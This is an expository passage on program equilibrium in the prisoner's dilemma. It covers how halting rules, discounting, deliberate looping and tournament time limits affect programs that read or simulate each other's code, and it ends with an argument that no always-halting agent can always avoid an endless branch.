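| Cooperate at once | C | C | 3 |
| Defect at once | D | D | 1 |
| Loop forever | ⊥ | ⊥ | 0 |
| Another copying program | ⊥ | ⊥ | 0 |

Under Fortnow's rule, a defector would get 4 if its opponent never halted, but no reply can get that payoff against the copying program. The copying program runs the reply on the same input that the reply receives in the real game, so it halts whenever the reply does. The best reply is therefore the program that returns C in the fewest steps. With δ = 1 − 10⁻¹², cooperating gives a higher payoff than defecting unless it takes about 1.1 trillion more steps, enough to shrink a payoff of 3 to 1.

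The discount also prevents the copying program from being part of any equilibrium between two programs. Suppose player 2 submits a program that cooperates with the exact text of the copying program and defects against everything else. Without a discount, neither player could gain by switching, because player 1 would earn at most 1 with any other program and player 2 already earns 3. With the discount, player 2 does slightly better by skipping the comparison and always cooperating. Player 1 should then switch to defection and earn 4. Fortnow's equilibrium programs avoid this because each one first compares the other's text. If the text isn't the expected one, the program simulates the opponent and punishes it, so a player who dropped the comparison to save time would lose much more than it gained.

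A program that simulates its opponent can also lose to one that doesn't. Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game by Slepnev in which two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both receive nothing. A human who knows that the other player can predict them writes 9, and the predictor's best reply is 1. If two programs simulate each other and each writes 10 minus the other's number, their equations are x = 10 − y and y = 10 − x. These equations have eleven definite solutions, from (0, 10) to (10, 0), but neither program ever returns, so both earn 0 under Fortnow's rule.

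### Looping on purpose

A player may also choose a program that loops in order to influence the opponent. Suppose player 1's program runs the opponent, returns D if the opponent returns C, and loops forever if the opponent returns D. Player 2 always cooperates. The payoffs are 4 and 0. If player 2 switches to defection, player 1's program never halts, and the result depends on the rule:

| Rule | Player 2's payoff after switching to D | Does player 2 gain? |
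|---|---|---|
| Fortnow's rule | 4, the best payoff for D | yes |
| Failure to halt counts as D | 1 | yes |
| Cooper and colleagues' rule without further restrictions | undefined, so D is not among the possible replies | no |

Under the last rule, the pair would count as an equilibrium even though player 2 earns 0 and could secure 1 by defecting in the ordinary game. In their general results about simulation, Cooper and colleagues exclude such pairs by requiring programs to halt "output independently". If a player replaces a program that halts against the others with any program that halts on the same inputs, all the programs must still halt. Player 1's program fails this test because it loops when a constant defector replaces the constant cooperator. With this requirement, each player's equilibrium payoff is at least what it could secure alone.

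Fortnow's rule makes looping a poor threat, since the player who loops gets 0 and the opponent gets its best payoff. This depends on 0 being no better than any other payoff in the game. Subtracting 5 from every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't change the ordinary game strategically, but mutual cooperation now gives each player −2, and the best reply to a copying program is to loop forever and get 0.

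Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, use only positive payoffs for this reason. They call it "tricky" to define what happens when one player finishes and the other never does, since the one who never finishes has in some sense not played at all. They also note that discounting encourages players to delay when payoffs are negative. Fortnow's earlier paper also uses positive payoffs for chess, giving 1 for a loss, 50 for a draw and 100 for a win, so losing is better than playing on forever.

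### Time limits in tournaments

Tournament organisers can't observe that a program will never halt, so they set time limits. Fortnow and Santhanam object that a fixed limit treats nearly identical performances very differently. A player who can factor a number in 101 seconds loses the whole payoff if the limit is 100, whereas discounting the payoff over time would reduce it only slightly.

The announcement of a *LessWrong* contest, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, includes a sample entry that simulates its opponent without risking a regress. It runs the opponent against a program that always cooperates, and cooperates if the opponent does. It halts quickly against its own copy because the copy, facing the constant cooperator, runs that cooperator against itself, gets C and returns C, so the outer program returns C too. The fixed test program acts as a base case,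 but an opponent can exploit this by cooperating only with the constant cooperator, which earns it 4 against the sample entry.

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* reports that 21 programs entered the contest. The top three, which scored 39, 38 and 36 points, all ignored the opponent's code and acted at random. With so few entries, this may reflect who took part more than the value of simulation.

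In the AXRP interview, Filan says that simple checks of the opponent's text were better than nothing in the Manifold tournament, which disqualified slow programs. A later tournament, *Who will win the second installment of the Manifold iterated prisoner's dilemma tournament?*, instead gave each program a function that ran other programs with a time limit. The function returns 1 for cooperation, 0 for defection, and "null" if time runs out or the answer is invalid. Unlike ⊥, "null" is a value that a program can act on, but it means only that no valid answer arrived in time.

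Disqualification also gives players a reason to be slow. Suppose a program idles until just before the time limit and then defects. An opponent that simulates it to the end uses almost all of its own time and may run out before returning an action. If the organisers rank players by total score, the slow program benefits when a rival loses points, even if its own score stays the same. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* considers how tournaments can avoid rewarding such spite. A simulator can protect itself by stopping each simulation early and treating an unfinished one as defection, but it will then also defect against slow cooperators.

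Language models now write such programs too. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language-model agents play a repeated game by submitting Python programs that can read each other's code. These programs can run forever, so the games also need a rule for halting.

### No program can always avoid the endless branch

An agent could avoid all these difficulties if it always halted and always chose an action whose branch finishes, whenever there is one. No program can do this. For any program q, consider a choice with these branches:

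- Taking the $5 runs q, pays out if q returns C, and loops forever if q returns D.
- Taking the $10 runs q, pays out if q returns D, and loops forever if q returns C.

Let q be a program that runs the agent on this same choice. q can describe the choice because it can obtain its own source code. If the agent takes the $5, q returns D, and if the agent takes the $10, q returns C. Whichever action the agent takes, the branch for that action runs forever, while the other branch would have paid.

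Running the branches in parallel removes the error, but the agent can still wait forever. The parallel agent runs one step of each branch in turn and takes the action whose branch finishes first. It halts if any branch finishes and runs forever otherwise. Given the program q, which runs the agent, it starts two branches that both run q, which runs the agent again, and so on. Neither branch finishes, so the agent runs forever instead of choosing the wrong action.

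In the earlier choice where the $5 branch runs forever, running the branches in parallel is better. An agent that evaluates the $5 branch first never reaches the $10 branch, while an agent that runs both sees the $10 after a few steps. If it also knows that no branch can pay more than $10, it can stop at once and ignore the branch that is still running, much as parallel or returns C without waiting for its other input.

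However, the first branch to finish may not be the best one. Suppose taking the $5 pays immediately, while taking the $10 runs some program r before paying. If an endless branch is worth nothing, the $10 is the better choice exactly when r halts. An agent that always halted and always chose correctly here would solve the halting problem, even though one of its branches is sure to finish. So any agent that always halts must sometimes either take $5 when it could have had $10 or choose a branch that never pays.

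The parallel agent can still keep a record of finished branches. The record only grows and its payoffs never change, so the best recorded payoff never falls. But the agent has no general way to tell when that payoff is final, so at any moment it has to decide whether to wait for a branch that might have a higher payoff.

With discounting, the choice depends on how likely the unfinished branch is to finish soon. Suppose the agent can take $5 now and thinks the $10 branch will finish on the next step with probability h. Waiting one step costs a fraction 1 − δ of the $5 and gains another $5 with probability h. If δ = 1 − 10⁻¹², waiting is worthwhile when h is above roughly one in a trillion. Fortnow and Santhanam point out that waiting a given number of steps costs the same proportion of the payoff no matter when the wait begins. So if h never changes, the agent should either take the $5 immediately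 or wait as long as it takes. If the agent instead thinks that a branch that has run for t steps will finish on the next one with probability about 1/t, it should give up after about a trillion steps.

A time limit of this kind ensures that the agent always acts, but its action may have no justification. If Omega predicts by running its own code, overriding the agent's answer leaves the loop p = p in place, so neither branch finishes and the agent's record stays empty. When time runs out, the agent can only take its default action. The least solution is undefined under both overrides, so comparing payoffs cannot justify one default over the other.
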